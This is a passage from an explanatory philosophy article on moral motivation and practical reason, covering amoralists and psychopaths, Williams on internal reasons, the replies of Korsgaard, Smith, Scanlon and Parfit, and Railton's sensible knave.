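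Deferred internalism fits some cognitivist theories more easily. According to Dreier, "good" refers roughly to a property that the speaker likes actions to have. Her past motives, or those of people around her, can determine which property that is. On this view, the aid worker's judgment is a belief about the property she used to care about, and she can keep that belief after losing the motives that helped determine what it is about.

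### Patients with frontal brain damage

Some philosophers have looked for real amoralists. In 2003 Roskies argued that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, are examples. People who suffer this damage as adults can keep their intelligence and do well on tests of moral reasoning, yet manage their lives and relationships badly. Most people sweat slightly when they see emotionally charged pictures, but these patients tend not to. Roskies took this as a sign that they make moral judgments without the usual motivation.

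The evidence was thin both that the patients had the relevant moral beliefs and that they lacked moral motivation. The best-known test of moral reasoning involved a single patient, known as EVR, and used imaginary dilemmas. Someone may reason well about what a stranger in a story should do without judging, at the moment of choice, that she herself must act. A person can also lack a skin response without lacking a motive. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine, and separately Cholbi, questioned both claims. Roskies answered that the patients do have moral beliefs, which they had acquired before their injuries.

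Even if she is right, the patients refute only some kinds of internalism. Conditional internalists can accept that the patients judge acts wrong and don't care, because their brain damage means they aren't psychologically normal. Deferred internalists can accept this too, at least for patients injured as adults, who presumably cared about morality beforehand.

### Psychopaths

People diagnosed as psychopaths might be better examples, since many seem never to have cared. They typically show little guilt or empathy, though they can say which acts are wrong. Kennett and Fine think psychopaths' apparent moral judgments are too erratic and inconsistent to show a real grasp of moral concepts. If so, psychopaths are not counterexamples to internalism.

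In 2010, Maaike Cima and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy people. Many of the dilemmas asked whether it was permissible to harm one person to save several. All three groups thought harm that involved direct physical contact was less permissible than harm at a distance, and the psychopaths' pattern of answers matched the others'. The researchers concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

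The study included only 14 psychopaths, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. It also measured what participants said about dilemmas, not how much their answers motivated them, so the conclusion that the psychopaths don't care rests largely on their diagnosis.

Eyal Aharoni and colleagues ran a larger study in 2012, with 109 prisoners who had varying degrees of psychopathy. The prisoners had to separate moral wrongs, such as hurting someone, from breaches of convention, which are wrong only because there is a rule against them. In earlier work, some psychopathic offenders had treated both kinds alike, perhaps condemning everything to make a good impression. Aharoni's team used a forced-choice format to prevent this. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict their accuracy, but IQ and some components of the psychopathy scores did. Julia Marshall and colleagues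 pooled the research in 2018 and found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and moral judgment.

These results make it harder to claim that psychopaths don't know what is wrong. But they can't rule out Hare's explanation, because a prisoner who is good at working out which acts other people condemn would do well on Aharoni's test whether or not he condemned them himself. Faraci and McPherson add that psychopaths seem indifferent to morality rather than to their own conclusions about what they ought to do. If psychopaths make real moral judgments, that might count more against moral rationalism than against internalism about "ought" in the broader sense.

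### What other people think

Philosophers' reactions to amoralists may depend on the theories they already hold, so Shaun Nichols asked people who weren't philosophers. He described a psychopathic criminal who says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. Nearly 85% of participants said that the man really understood that hurting others is morally wrong. Nichols concluded that internalism doesn't capture the ordinary concept of moral judgment.

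Björnsson, John Eriksson, Caj Strandberg, Fredrik Björklund and Ragnar Francén Olinder tried to repeat the study and got quite different results. In further surveys, reported in 2015, they found that people were more willing to say that an unmoved person *understands* that an act is wrong than that he *believes* it is. This matters because people might hear "he understands that it's wrong" as "he knows the rule". They concluded that most participants probably had some internalist conception of moral belief.

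Professional philosophers were also almost evenly split in the 2020 survey, and PhilPapers reports that another 356 respondents skipped the question or said they weren't familiar enough with it. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) compares the results with those of a 2009 survey, using similar departments and counting only people who chose a single answer. Internalism fell from 34.9% to 29.6%, while externalism rose from 29.8% to 33.2%. But the two views were tied both times among philosophers who answered both surveys, so the change may be due more to different people answering than to anyone changing their mind. Bourget and Chalmers found that specialists differed significantly from other philosophers on some questions, but moral motivation was not one of them.

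### What the evidence could settle

Internalism is usually a claim about what the concept of a moral judgment requires, so a single real amoralist would refute simple internalism. Finding none would prove very little, because an amoralist might be possible even if none has ever existed. To identify one, we first have to decide what counts as a moral judgment, and Antti Kauppinen worries that internalists and externalists will each interpret the same patient in the way that suits their view.

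Surveys can show how people use words, but Francén Olinder has suggested that different people, including philosophers, have different concepts of a moral judgment. If so, internalism might be true of some people's concept and false of others', and the dispute over amoralists would be partly verbal.

Internalists can also treat their view as a discovery about what moral judgments are, like chemists' discovery of what water is. Jesse Prinz argues this way, citing evidence that moral thinking goes with heightened emotion, that inducing emotions can change people's moral judgments, and that people with emotional deficits tend to judge differently. He thinks the best explanation is that moral judgments consist of emotional attitudes, which would make them motivating by nature. An externalist can answer that emotions might regularly cause moral judgments, or result from them, without constituting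 them.

If Prinz is right, internalism could be true even though nothing in our concepts rules out an amoralist. But internalism would then depend on a theory of what moral judgments are, so noncognitivists could no longer use it as independent evidence for their own theory.

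## Whether reason alone can give someone a new aim

Even if noncognitivists are wrong and Ana's judgment that Ben ought to have helped is a true belief, that fact might give Ben no reason to help. The Humean argument about reasons needs the separate premise that a fact gives someone a reason only if it bears on what he wants. The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of a claim like this, though his version is much more favourable to the rationalist than Hume's.

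### Owen Wingrave and his family

Williams's *Internal and external reasons* (1981) borrows an example from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family tell him he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers and family pride requires it. Owen hates everything about military life. His family might say there is a reason for him to join, and they wouldn't withdraw the claim if they learned that nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist.

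"Owen has a reason to enlist" can be read in two ways. On the internal reading, it is true only if enlisting would serve some motive Owen has. On the external reading, which his family intend, it can be true whatever his motives are. Williams thinks only internal claims are true. In his later formulation, a person has a reason to do something only if she could decide to do it by deliberating soundly from her existing motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such views "reasons internalism". They differ from motivational internalism, which is about moral judgments.

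The simplest internal view is that people have a reason to do whatever would satisfy one of their desires. Williams rejects this view using the example of a man who wants a gin and tonic and thinks that a bottle of petrol contains gin. The man believes he has a reason to mix the stuff with tonic and drink it, but he has none. People can also have reasons they don't know about. If Ben had cared about the neighbour but hadn't heard that her heating was off, he would have had a reason to go round.

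Williams also thinks deliberation does much more than identify means. Someone can work out how to fit two aims into one evening, or decide which of two conflicting aims matters more to her. She can settle what an aim amounts to, such as what would make an evening entertaining. She can also imagine an outcome more fully, which may destroy her desire for it or create a desire she didn't have. Her motives don't have to be selfish, or to be desires in the ordinary sense, since Williams also counts loyalties, long-term projects, habits of evaluation and patterns of emotional reaction.

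So Ben may have a reason to help even though he feels no inclination to. Perhaps he would find that he cared if he pictured the neighbour sitting in her coat in the dark, or remembered the week his own boiler broke. Williams sees no sharp boundary between rational thought and inspiration or even conversion, so it is often unclear whether someone has a reason, and he regards this as a merit of his account.

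But if no amount of accurate information, reflection or imagination would make Ben care, he has no reason to help. Williams accepts the same result for a man who needs medicine. When such a man says he has no interest in his health, we usually insist that he has a reason to take the medicine, because we suspect that at some level he must want to be well. If he really doesn't, and no sound deliberation would change that, Williams says he has no reason to take it. Williams adds that we can seldom know this about anyone.

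### The argument against external reasons

Williams starts from the premise that if something is a reason for acting, it must be possible for someone to act for that reason, and the reason would then help explain what she did. An external reason can't explain an action by itself, since it is supposed to exist even when the person isn't motivated. If Owen did enlist, the explanation would be his *belief* that family honour gave him a reason to.

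Williams grants that this belief would motivate Owen. But a man who holds it has a suitable motive, so he has an internal reason too. To find out what is special about external reasons, we have to ask how Owen could come to hold the belief. A defender of external reasons thinks that he would come to the belief, and so to the motive, by considering the matter correctly, not by being won over by his family's stirring speeches. Her claim therefore seems to imply that if Owen deliberated rationally, he would end up motivated to enlist, whatever motives he started with.

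Williams thinks that no claim of this sort could be true, because deliberation has to start from some motive. If Owen already has a motive from which he could reason his way to enlisting, his reason to enlist is internal; otherwise, he has nothing from which to reason to that conclusion.

Williams is still willing to call someone like Ben selfish, inconsiderate or cruel, and to say that things would be better if he were different. He objects only to calling Ben irrational, a charge he describes as "bluff" when nothing in Ben's own motives supports it.

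Most readers side with Owen in Williams's example of the Wingrave family, but this may not support Williams's view, because someone who believes in external reasons can side with Owen too. She can hold that family honour isn't a reason for anybody to become a soldier. Williams anticipates this objection and answers that the Wingraves presumably mean the same by "reason" as she does when she makes a claim about external reasons that she thinks is true, and that they surely don't mean that rational deliberation would make Owen want to enlist. This is a fair point against anyone who defines external reasons by what deliberation would produce, but not every rationalist does.

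Williams's argument also depends on conceding that believing something to be a reason is enough to motivate a person. This matters to noncognitivists because it implies that either some beliefs motivate or this "belief" is really something else, such as a plan. Williams doesn't have to decide which is true, because his conclusion is about reasons.

### Korsgaard on listening to reason

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher who develops Immanuel Kant's ethics, replied to Hume and Williams in "Skepticism about Practical Reason" (1986). She distinguishes content scepticism, which is doubt about whether reason tells us what to aim at, from motivational scepticism, which is doubt about whether reason could move us even if it did. She argues that motivational scepticism depends entirely on content scepticism, though Humeans often treat it as an independent problem for Kant.

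She agrees with Williams that reasons must be able to motivate, but she takes this to mean only that they "must be capable of motivating rational persons" (quoted in Russell, *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*). People aren't always rational, so a reason may fail to move someone and still be a reason for him. Similarly, a sound proof may fail to convince a tired or stubborn student, but that doesn't mean the proof is flawed.

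Korsgaard thinks that even reasoning about means can fail to move someone. We can imagine a being that understands which actions would bring about its ends but isn't moved to take them. Rage, grief or illness can bring people close to that condition. Suppose that Ben wants his neighbour to be warm and knows that the heater would be enough, but doesn't get up. Korsgaard calls this "true irrationality". On her reading, Hume has to say that Ben doesn't really want the neighbour to be warm, or that he wants something else more. If so, Hume's view implies that nobody can fail to take the means to their own ends, and it is hard to see how a rule to take those means could guide anyone if nobody could break it.

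She therefore replies that Williams assumes a person deliberates only from their ends and desires. But a person's motives might also include a capacity to be moved by reason itself, which every rational being would have. If Ben has that capacity, he can deliberate from his existing motives to helping, provided that reason requires him to help. Williams's argument against Kant therefore depends on an assumption about what reason requires.

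Korsgaard's 1986 argument therefore doesn't settle whether Ben is irrational, because it leaves open what reason requires. If reason requires people to help a neighbour in need, Ben is irrational when he knows his neighbour is in need and doesn't respond. If it requires only that people pursue their ends effectively, he may be callous but still fully rational.

Humeans have answers to both halves of the argument. In *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*, Sinhababu explains how a person can fail by his own standards without any special power of reason. He distinguishes a desire's general strength from its force at a given moment. A vivid experience can give a desire more force than its strength warrants. Ben may care more about the neighbour than about the film overall, but the film is more vivid to him because she is behind a wall. He acts irrationally because he acts on the desire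 that is weaker overall. If this is right, Humeans can allow for genuine irrationality, at least in many cases.

Russell disputes the claim that motivational scepticism has no force of its own. He imagines someone who says that there are cold flames, which have no heat but can still set things alight. When asked how, this person answers that flames must ignite flammable things, or else those things aren't flammable, and that when ignition fails we can usually find a cause, such as damp. Russell thinks Korsgaard's account is similarly evasive. She can explain why reason sometimes fails to move people, but when it succeeds she says only that they were rational. A Humean can say more, because on his account reasons take their force from desires. *Practical reason and the requirements of internalism* makes a related objection, that Korsgaard's requirement on reasons, when read in a Kantian way,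 begs the question against Humeans about what "rational" means.

Russell's complaint is fair, though it may prove less than he hopes. If a desire is just a disposition to act, explaining Ana's action by her desire doesn't reveal much of a mechanism either. The Humean's advantage is that we know from hunger and thirst that desires exist, whereas the two sides disagree about whether pure reason can motivate. Even if Russell is right, Korsgaard has shown that Ben's lack of motivation isn't by itself evidence that he has no reason.

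### From means to ends

Rationalists also argue from a claim that Humeans accept, that people ought to take the means to their ends. This requirement applies to everyone, whatever they want, so at least one requirement of reason seems not to depend on desire. Once Humeans accept one such requirement, they seem to have no principled objection to others.

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard (1997) argues that nothing could require us to take the means to our ends unless some principle told us which ends to adopt. If Ben wants to count the bathroom tiles but has no reason to, it is odd to say that he ought to fetch a torch so that he can count them properly.

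In *Against All Reason?*, Stephen Finlay doubts that there is a rule requiring people to take the means to their ends. A genuine requirement must be one that we can reasonably expect people to meet and that they could also violate. Finlay considers several versions of the rule and finds that each passes one of these tests and fails the other. For example, if having an end partly consists in being disposed to take the means to it, it is hard to find someone who has the end and breaks the rule.

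A Humean could also accept the rule but refuse to go further. The rule requires Ben to make his ends and actions consistent, which he can do by giving up an end as well as by getting off the sofa. It doesn't require him to care about anyone, and an argument that reason requires consistency gives us little ground for thinking that it also requires concern for others.

### Smith's fully rational adviser

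Smith's account in *The Moral Problem* starts much closer to Williams. On this account, a person has a normative reason to do what she would want her actual self to do if she were fully rational. (Railton uses a similar device to explain what is good for a person.) Sobel (1999) writes in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that a fully rational person, in Smith's sense, has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. Smith takes these conditions from Williams and adds that she isn't depressed or apathetic, and that she tries to make her desires as a whole coherent and justified.

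Smith treats the fully rational person as an adviser, not a model to copy. He gives the example of a man who wants only to have as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. An apple would do him more good in the long run than a chocolate, and his fully rational counterpart would eat the apple. But if the man could resist the chocolate only by causing himself bad enough pain, his counterpart would want him to eat the chocolate.

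This lets Smith explain how a belief can produce a desire. Suppose Ana comes to believe that, if she were fully rational, she would want herself to take the heater round, but she has no desire to do it. Her belief conflicts with her lack of desire, and reason requires her to resolve the conflict. She could drop the belief, but if she has good grounds for it, she will, so far as she is rational, acquire the desire instead.

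Smith can therefore accept the Humean theory of motivation while rejecting the strong Humean premise. A Humean may suspect that Ana is relying on an older desire to do whatever she has reason to do. Smith can reply that a tendency towards coherence isn't another desire, just as a tendency to draw valid conclusions isn't another belief. This reply also gives Nagel's account of motivated desires something it needed, a good explanation of how a belief could rationally lead to a desire.

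On Smith's account, Ben is irrational by his own standards if he believes that his fully rational self would want him to help but still has no desire to. If he has never considered what his fully rational self would want, or is wrong about it, he may be ignorant of a reason to help. But he has that reason only if his fully rational self would in fact want him to help, and nothing so far guarantees that.

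### Would rational agents agree?

Williams accepts that Ana and Ben might have different reasons because they start from different motives. Smith can't accept this about morality, since a moral requirement is supposed to apply to Ben whatever he wants. In *The Moral Problem* he therefore required all fully rational agents to converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. He needed this to hold for every possible rational being, because even if everyone alive happened to want only pleasure, their agreement would still be an accident.

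Smith's view allows rational agents to have different tastes. If Smith likes beer and someone else likes wine, both can agree that a person who prefers wine has a reason to go to the bar with the good wine, because preferences count as part of a person's circumstances. Sobel considers this a clever answer, but shows how much agreement it still requires. He borrows Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. Gibbard's dislike of spinach is a taste, because he would be willing to eat it if he came to like it. His opposition to cruelty is an ideal, because he wants not to be cruel even in a situation where he would enjoy it. For Smith to be right, rational agents would have to agree about which of their preferences are ideals, and share those ideals. The agreement would have to extend well beyond morality. For example, some people want to dress fashionably even on days when they don't feel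 like it, but don't think that anyone else has to.

Smith's main evidence for expecting so much agreement was that moral argument tends to bring people to agree, and has ended some disagreements that once looked permanent. Sobel replies that much of that agreement came from bad arguments, from religious authority, or from arguments with people who were in no position to object or who already shared a moral vocabulary and upbringing. We would need cases in which facts and logic led people from radically different cultures to agree. Sobel remarks that we can't make ourselves right "by killing dissenters", so even complete agreement among the living wouldn't settle the matter.

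Sobel also doubts that reasons require convergence. He likes chocolate ice cream more than vanilla, and he thinks that alone gives him a reason to choose it. He also thinks it would be absurd if his reason to avoid pain depended on what every other possible rational being would want. Smith has since accepted part of this. He now thinks that only moral reasons have to be the same for everyone, and that people may rationally build their lives on whatever other desires they happen to have.

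The deeper problem is how to define "fully rational." Sobel points out that Smith could guarantee convergence by counting people as having deliberated properly only if they reach certain approved conclusions. But then Ben would fail to be fully rational simply because he doesn't care about his neighbour, which is what the rationalist was trying to prove. To avoid this, Smith defined rationality by coherence and information, without mentioning any particular aim. But agents with very different aims may all satisfy that definition. The Humean complaint that "fully rational" already assumes the moral conclusion is therefore only half right about Smith, since he didn't assume it but couldn't show that people would agree without it.

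Smith himself now calls the book's attempt to establish convergence "a failure". He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who make their own views as coherent as possible. Each carefully considers the other's premises and finds grounds to reject them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, and Shcanlon ends up a contractualist, someone who thinks that right and wrong depend on principles that people could justify to one another. At least one of them must have started from premises that don't deserve belief. But Smith couldn't say which without already knowing what is desirable, and he was relying on convergence to show that anything is desirable.

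### Smith's second attempt

His replacement begins with the idea of an agent. Some kinds of thing come with a standard for judging their members. A parasite lives off another creature, so it is good as a parasite if it does this well. An agent has beliefs about means and acts on them to satisfy its desires, and Smith thinks agents can also be ranked by how well they do what agents do. At the top are ideal agents, who do what they have most reason to do and would also do so in different circumstances.

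An ideal agent of the Humean sort is vulnerable because her present self may spoil the chances of her future self, who may want different things, and because other people may get in her way. Smith argues that agents would be more secure if they all also wanted everyone to have the abilities needed to gain knowledge and satisfy desires, and wanted not to interfere themselves with anyone's use of those abilities. He concludes that these two desires are part of what makes an agent ideal. If so, all possible ideal agents share them, and everyone has a reason to help others and not to interfere. In *The Ethics of Agency* (2025), he compares the resulting two moral principles to a consequentialist one, about promoting good results, and a deontological one, about limits on how we may treat people.

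On this version, Ben lacks a desire that any ideal agent would have, and he has a reason to help his neighbour, though it may not be decisive. Smith admits that the argument leaves the content and weight of these reasons very vague, and he expects people to settle much of this by agreeing on social rules.

The new convergence is more modest and easier to believe in than the old one, though the argument for it has a gap that a Humean will notice first. Ben would be more secure if other people didn't interfere with him, but it doesn't follow that he has any reason not to interfere with them, especially if he is powerful enough to get away with it. Smith deals with this by supposing that ideal agents live among other ideal agents, and by preferring whichever theory of reasons makes their success most secure. It isn't obvious why that makes a theory more likely to be true, since the world may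 be one where even a flawless agent can be thwarted. Smith postpones the argument that his conception of an ideal agent is the best one.

### Scanlon and Parfit on reasons as facts

Scanlon and Parfit reject the question that Williams and Smith are both trying to answer. They don't think a claim about someone's reasons is a claim about what he would want after deliberating, however rational he is. According to a review of Scanlon in The New York Review of Books, they object because a claim about reasons is about how people *should* be motivated, which is a different kind of truth from a fact about how they would be motivated, even if they were fully informed.

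In Parfit's (2001) example, the fact that calling an ambulance might save someone's life is itself the reason to call, whether or not the caller cares. He contrasts desire-based theories, on which all our reasons for acting come from our desires or aims, with value-based theories, on which they come from facts about what is worth achieving. In *Reasons and motivation*, Parfit (1997) even says that all reasons are external in Williams's sense. This gives him a better answer about the man who has no interest in his health. The man has a good reason to take the medicine because it would save his life, and his indifference only makes it likely that he won't.

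In *Normativity* (2006), Parfit retells a story that shows how far apart the two sides are. A young Swiss guest of Hare's had read a book by Camus and decided, in despair, that nothing matters. Hare asked him what the word "matters" is for. They agreed that people use it to express concern, and since the guest was plainly concerned about several things, Hare told him that he couldn't mean what he said. The guest ate a hearty breakfast the next morning. Parfit notes that Hare never reminded the guest that some things, such as suffering, do matter. Parfit thinks the word has a use that Hare did not understand. Hare thought nobody understood this use, because he had never met anyone who could say what difference it would make if values were objective.

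According to Scanlon and Parfit, the neighbour's being cold is a reason for Ben to help, and he fails to see it or to give it enough weight. But that needn't make him irrational. Scanlon mainly calls people irrational when their attitudes conflict with their own judgments about reasons. Ben would be irrational if he concluded that he had decisive reason to go and then felt no inclination to. If he thinks he has no reason, he is mistaken about reasons, in a way we call callous. Interviewed in 3:16am's *what we owe each other*, Scanlon says he doesn't believe that every rational agent must recognise Kant's supreme moral principle.

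Scanlon and Williams would therefore both call Ben unkind, and neither would accuse him of bad logic. They disagree about whether he is also overlooking a reason to get up. Williams would ask what saying so adds to the complaint that Ben is unkind. Scanlon could answer that the complaint already implies it, since we would hardly blame Ben for ignoring his neighbour's need if we thought it gave him no reason to do anything.

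Even if there are such facts, we still need to explain why believing in them would move anyone. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Being Realistic About Reasons*, a review of Scanlon's 2014 book, separates the question of why people *are* motivated by their beliefs about reasons from the question of why they *must* be. Scanlon can answer the first by saying that rational people simply respond to what they take to be reasons, in action as in belief, and need nothing further to move them. The second is harder for him. Kurth (2018), in *Being realistic about motivation*, thinks Scanlon can't explain why it is irrational not to do what you judge you have most reason to do, because his account of such judgments lacks a supporting theory of the mind. Kurth suggests borrowing one from philosophers who regard emotions as cognitive states that produce motivation. Ana's compassion would then be a way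 of grasping that her neighbour's need matters, and it would move her as emotions do.

A noncognitivist will find this too complicated. If Gibbard is right that judging something to be a reason is planning to give it weight, then the planning explains why the judgment moves people, and we don't need a separate kind of fact. Parfit would object that this account leaves nothing for Ana to be right about, but that is a loss only if such facts exist.

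### How the replies compare

Korsgaard's reply is the easiest to defend because it claims the least. It shows that someone can have a reason and not be moved by it, but it doesn't show that Ben has one. Scanlon and Parfit say directly that he does, without having to prove that all rational agents would agree. But they must accept facts about reasons that we can't explain in other terms, and they give the Humean little explanation of why these facts should matter to a person who doesn't already care.

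Smith's reply does more to answer the argument from motivation, because it explains how a moral belief could move rational people even if Hume was right about motivation. But it requires convergence, meaning that all fully rational people would want the same things to be done in the same circumstances. Smith concedes that his first argument for convergence failed, and his second depends on a disputed idea of what makes an agent ideal. Copp (1997), in *Belief, reason, and motivation*, denies that what we have reason to do is what we would want if we were fully rational. If Copp is right, even convergence wouldn't be enough to support Smith's reply.

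If rational agents wouldn't converge, an error theorist could still accept Smith's account of how belief leads to desire. Suppose Ana persuades Ben that he would want to help if he were fully rational. If he is coherent enough to respond, he may start wanting to help and carry the heater next door, even if she is wrong.

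## Railton's first reply: moral facts need not move everyone

Scanlon and Parfit insist that Ben has a reason to help his neighbour regardless of what he wants, and Smith has tried twice to prove something similar. Peter Railton thinks moral realists don't need this claim. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he accepts that reason is instrumental. If helping would serve nothing that Ben wants, he may have no reason to help, but it can still be a fact that he ought to.

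The Humean argument about reasons challenges only the kind of moral facts rationalists believe in, but many people infer from it that there are no moral facts at all. That inference depends on a thesis Railton rejects, which he calls Hume's thesis of practicality. According to this thesis, moral facts, if there were any, would have to give all rational beings a reason to act, whatever their desires.

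### Rightness from a social point of view

Railton's account of rightness can sound like rationalism. He observes that we make moral assessments mainly when more than one person's interests are at stake, and that we don't automatically side with the strongest or most prestigious party. He infers that moral norms reflect a kind of rationality from "a social point of view" rather than any one person's. Roughly, an act is right if people would rationally approve of it when they had full and vivid information and counted the interests of everyone affected equally.

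A utilitarian, a Kantian and even a noncognitivist could accept this formula, each with a different idea of what "rationally" means. Railton means instrumental rationality, so for him the right act is the one that best promotes what is good for the people affected, taken together. A person's good is roughly what she would want for herself if she were fully informed. The resulting theory is consequentialist, but it isn't classical utilitarianism, because Railton doesn't assume that everyone's interests reduce to a single good such as happiness. He does assume that we can compare one person's interests with another's, and that fully informed people would largely agree about these comparisons.

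On this account, Ben ought to take the heater round, because he would miss a few minutes of his film but spare his neighbour a freezing night. But Railton says there is no guarantee that what best serves everyone's interests together will also serve Ben's own ends. If Ben sees what morality requires and ignores it, a rationalist who calls morality a requirement of reason would say that he reasons badly, while Railton would say only that his conduct falls short of a standard that takes everyone's interests into account.

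Railton calls his definition of "right" a "reforming" one, since he isn't reporting what people already mean by the word. He accepts that someone can always ask whether an act that is rational from an impartial standpoint really is right. He thinks no one can prove a definition, but some are better than others. A good definition of "right" should express a notion that we recognise as rightness and help us build theories that explain what happens in the world.

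### Why argument about science also depends on ends

Noncognitivists often argue for a gap between facts and values by pointing to disagreement. Two people with different ultimate values might know all the same facts, reason without error, and still disagree about what is right. Ayer concluded that moral argument is possible only between people who already share some values. Factual disputes seem different, because any rational person should agree when given enough evidence.

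Railton replies that if reason is instrumental, evidence can't compel people whatever their ends either. Forming beliefs is an activity like any other, and a person has reason to do it carefully only so far as this serves her ends. Suppose a man wants above all to keep his religious faith, and careful inquiry would destroy it. On the instrumental view, he may have no reason to inquire carefully. Scientific argument therefore also presupposes that people have certain ends, so the contrast Ayer wanted between scientific and moral argument disappears.

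It doesn't follow that scientific truth depends on what people want. Railton distinguishes whether it is rational for someone to hold a belief from whether the belief is well supported. A belief's support depends on whether a reliable process produced it. The man's faith might serve his ends very well and still have little support. Railton draws a similar distinction in ethics between what serves Ben's ends and what is right.

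A rationalist could use the same comparison against Railton. Most of us think that dark clouds give a person some reason to expect rain, whatever she wants. If so, some reasons don't depend on desire, and moral reasons might be like them. To resist this, Railton has to say that reasons for belief depend on our ends too, which many people will find harder to accept than his view of morality.

### The sensible knave

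Hume had a better way to separate facts from values. He thought that moral facts, unlike the facts of logic or science, must give everyone a reason to act. If he was right, the instrumental view of reason rules out moral facts but is compatible with the others.

To show that moral facts need not move everyone, Railton borrows a character from Hume. The "sensible knave" breaks his word, cheats and steals whenever it suits him, and Hume seems to have recognised that it may be impossible to show that such a man has a reason to be just. Hume also held that justice is a virtue directed at the general welfare. Railton imagines the knave accepting this account and admitting, "Yes, my attitude is unjust," and then asking, "But what is that to me?"

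The knave understands his own words perfectly. He knows what the general welfare is and why most people care about it. He can tell people and institutions that are just from those that only seem so, and he relies on the difference when he plans his schemes. He thinks moralists tell myths about justice, such as that it is its own reward. But he thinks they also tell myths about wealth, such as that the rich are never truly happy, and he doesn't doubt that wealth exists.

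Railton concludes that measuring something against a standard is different from valuing what meets the standard. A vegetarian might be able to grade steaks as accurately as a butcher. Railton agrees with Hume that valuing something involves some motivation, since we wouldn't believe a person who claimed to value honesty but never felt any urge to be honest, even when it was easy. The knave judges correctly what is just but doesn't value justice. If someone can do that, a moral judgment need not move the person who makes it, and a moral fact need not give everyone a reason to act.

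A noncognitivist might reply that the knave uses "unjust" to report what other people condemn, as Hare's criminal uses "wrong", but this isn't very convincing because the knave may disagree with everyone around him about which institutions are just. A more serious problem is that Railton chose the word "unjust" and borrowed a definition that already makes justice a matter of fact, which a noncognitivist can reject. If the knave said instead, "I ought not to cheat, but what is that to me?", a noncognitivist would doubt that he meant the first half. The example therefore shows that a realist can coherently deny the practicality thesis, but it won't persuade someone who thinks "ought" works differently.

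Rationalists can also answer that the knave's question shows only that he doesn't see a reason to be just. Korsgaard argued that people can fail to respond to reasons they have. To show that the knave really has no reason, Railton needs the instrumental view. He adopts it because he thinks it is the clearest account we have of what it is to have a reason, but he doesn't try to refute the alternatives. His argument is most effective against Humeans who share his view of reason and infer from it that there are no moral facts.

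### An "ought" without a reason

Railton says it can be true that Ben ought to help even if nothing Ben wants, or would want if he were well informed, gives him a reason to. On Railton's view, this is possible because what is right depends on the interests of everyone affected, not just Ben's. Railton says it could likewise be true that he himself ought to be more generous, even if generosity would promote none of his ends and not be in his interest.

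Railton argues that, in logic, we already accept that someone may have no reason to do what he ought to do. In his example, a man has mixed up his memories of two past acquaintances, so two of his most trivial beliefs contradict each other. Logically, he ought not to hold both. But he would have to check an enormous number of beliefs to find the mistake, and the mistake may never make any difference to him. Railton compares the search to leaving home in suburban New Jersey to hunt alligators in a Georgia swamp, in case one is ever stranded there unarmed. The man has no reason to search, but holding contradictory beliefs is still an error.

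One could say he has a tiny reason to look, since the contradiction might conceivably cause trouble one day. Railton doesn't mind, because in that sense everyone has a tiny reason to do almost anything, including act morally. The practicality thesis would then be true but uninteresting.

Logical standards aren't arbitrary just because someone may have no reason to meet them. There are good general grounds for being logical, since contradictions are always false and valid inferences never lead from truth to falsehood. Railton thinks there are also good general grounds for doing what is right, because doing so is rational from an impartial point of view.

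The parallel is helpful but incomplete. A man whose beliefs contradict each other takes something false to be true, so he fails by a standard that comes with having beliefs at all. But Ben's evening on the sofa need not conflict with anything he accepts. The comparison shows that a standard can apply to people who have no reason to meet it, but this is also true of etiquette. Someone who eats peas off his knife has bad manners even if he doesn't care, and few of us think this matters much. Railton still has to explain why morality matters more than etiquette.

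### What gives morality its hold

Railton explains this by what people care about. We care about logic because we often want to know whether our thinking is likely to lead to the truth, and not just whether it suits our private goals. We also often want to justify our conduct from a general standpoint. When Ana asks Ben the next morning why he stayed in, he can say the film was good, but he may wish he had an answer that the neighbour could accept too.

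Railton cites the history of religion and ideology as evidence that this wish is common and powerful. People have given up their interests and even their lives for causes, partly because they believed these causes were justified from everyone's point of view. He writes that "morality is ideology that has faced the facts." The same history suggests that people can satisfy the wish with a false justification.

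The wish resembles the general desire to do right that Smith calls a fetish, but on Railton's account people can also care directly about their neighbours.

The wish to justify oneself won't always be strong enough, so Railton also looks to social arrangements. He thinks we should ask how to change the way we live so that acting morally more often serves the ends people will actually have, rather than try to present morality as rationally compelling whatever a person's ends are. If the tenants in Ben's building relied on each other for repairs and childcare, for example, he might have an ordinary reason to carry the heater over even if he disliked his neighbour. Conflicts of interest and unequal power make such changes harder to achieve.

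### Does morality lose its authority?

Railton holds that a moral requirement can apply to someone who has no reason to obey it. Telling Ben that he ought to be moral may seem pointless if he can truthfully say he has no reason to be, but Railton thinks this worry comes from assuming the opposite. That assumption would let a person escape his duties by having knavish desires, whereas on Railton's view no one's desires exempt him from them.

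Railton contrasts his view with Gilbert Harman's. Harman, an American philosopher, holds that what a person morally ought to do depends on what he has reason to do. He thought it odd to say that Hitler ought not to have murdered six million Jews, but not odd to call him evil. Railton finds it much odder to call Hitler evil yet deny that he ought to have acted differently.

Railton also asks how many of us would think morality more important if someone proved that moral conduct serves even the most repugnant ends. Probably not many would. But Korsgaard and Smith instead hope to show that a rational person wouldn't have such ends, or would also have better ones, and a proof of that might well make morality seem more important.

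Another complaint is that the theory gives no guidance to people who don't already care about others and little new guidance to people who do. Railton accepts that it may give the knave no reason to change, but he holds that the knave has moral obligations whether or not he has a reason to fulfil them.

The complaint seems less fair when applied to people who do care, because they are often wrong about what is good for others or fail to notice whose interests they are ignoring. Railton suggests that we can criticise our moral intuitions by asking where they came from. We should question even a firmly held intuition if nothing in its history would have pushed people towards giving everyone's interests their due.

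Railton's standard is rather vague, however. He doesn't say how to count people who will exist only if we decide to create them, and there may be several equally reasonable ways to be impartial. He thinks we can't know in advance how many moral questions have definite answers.

### Moral Twin Earth

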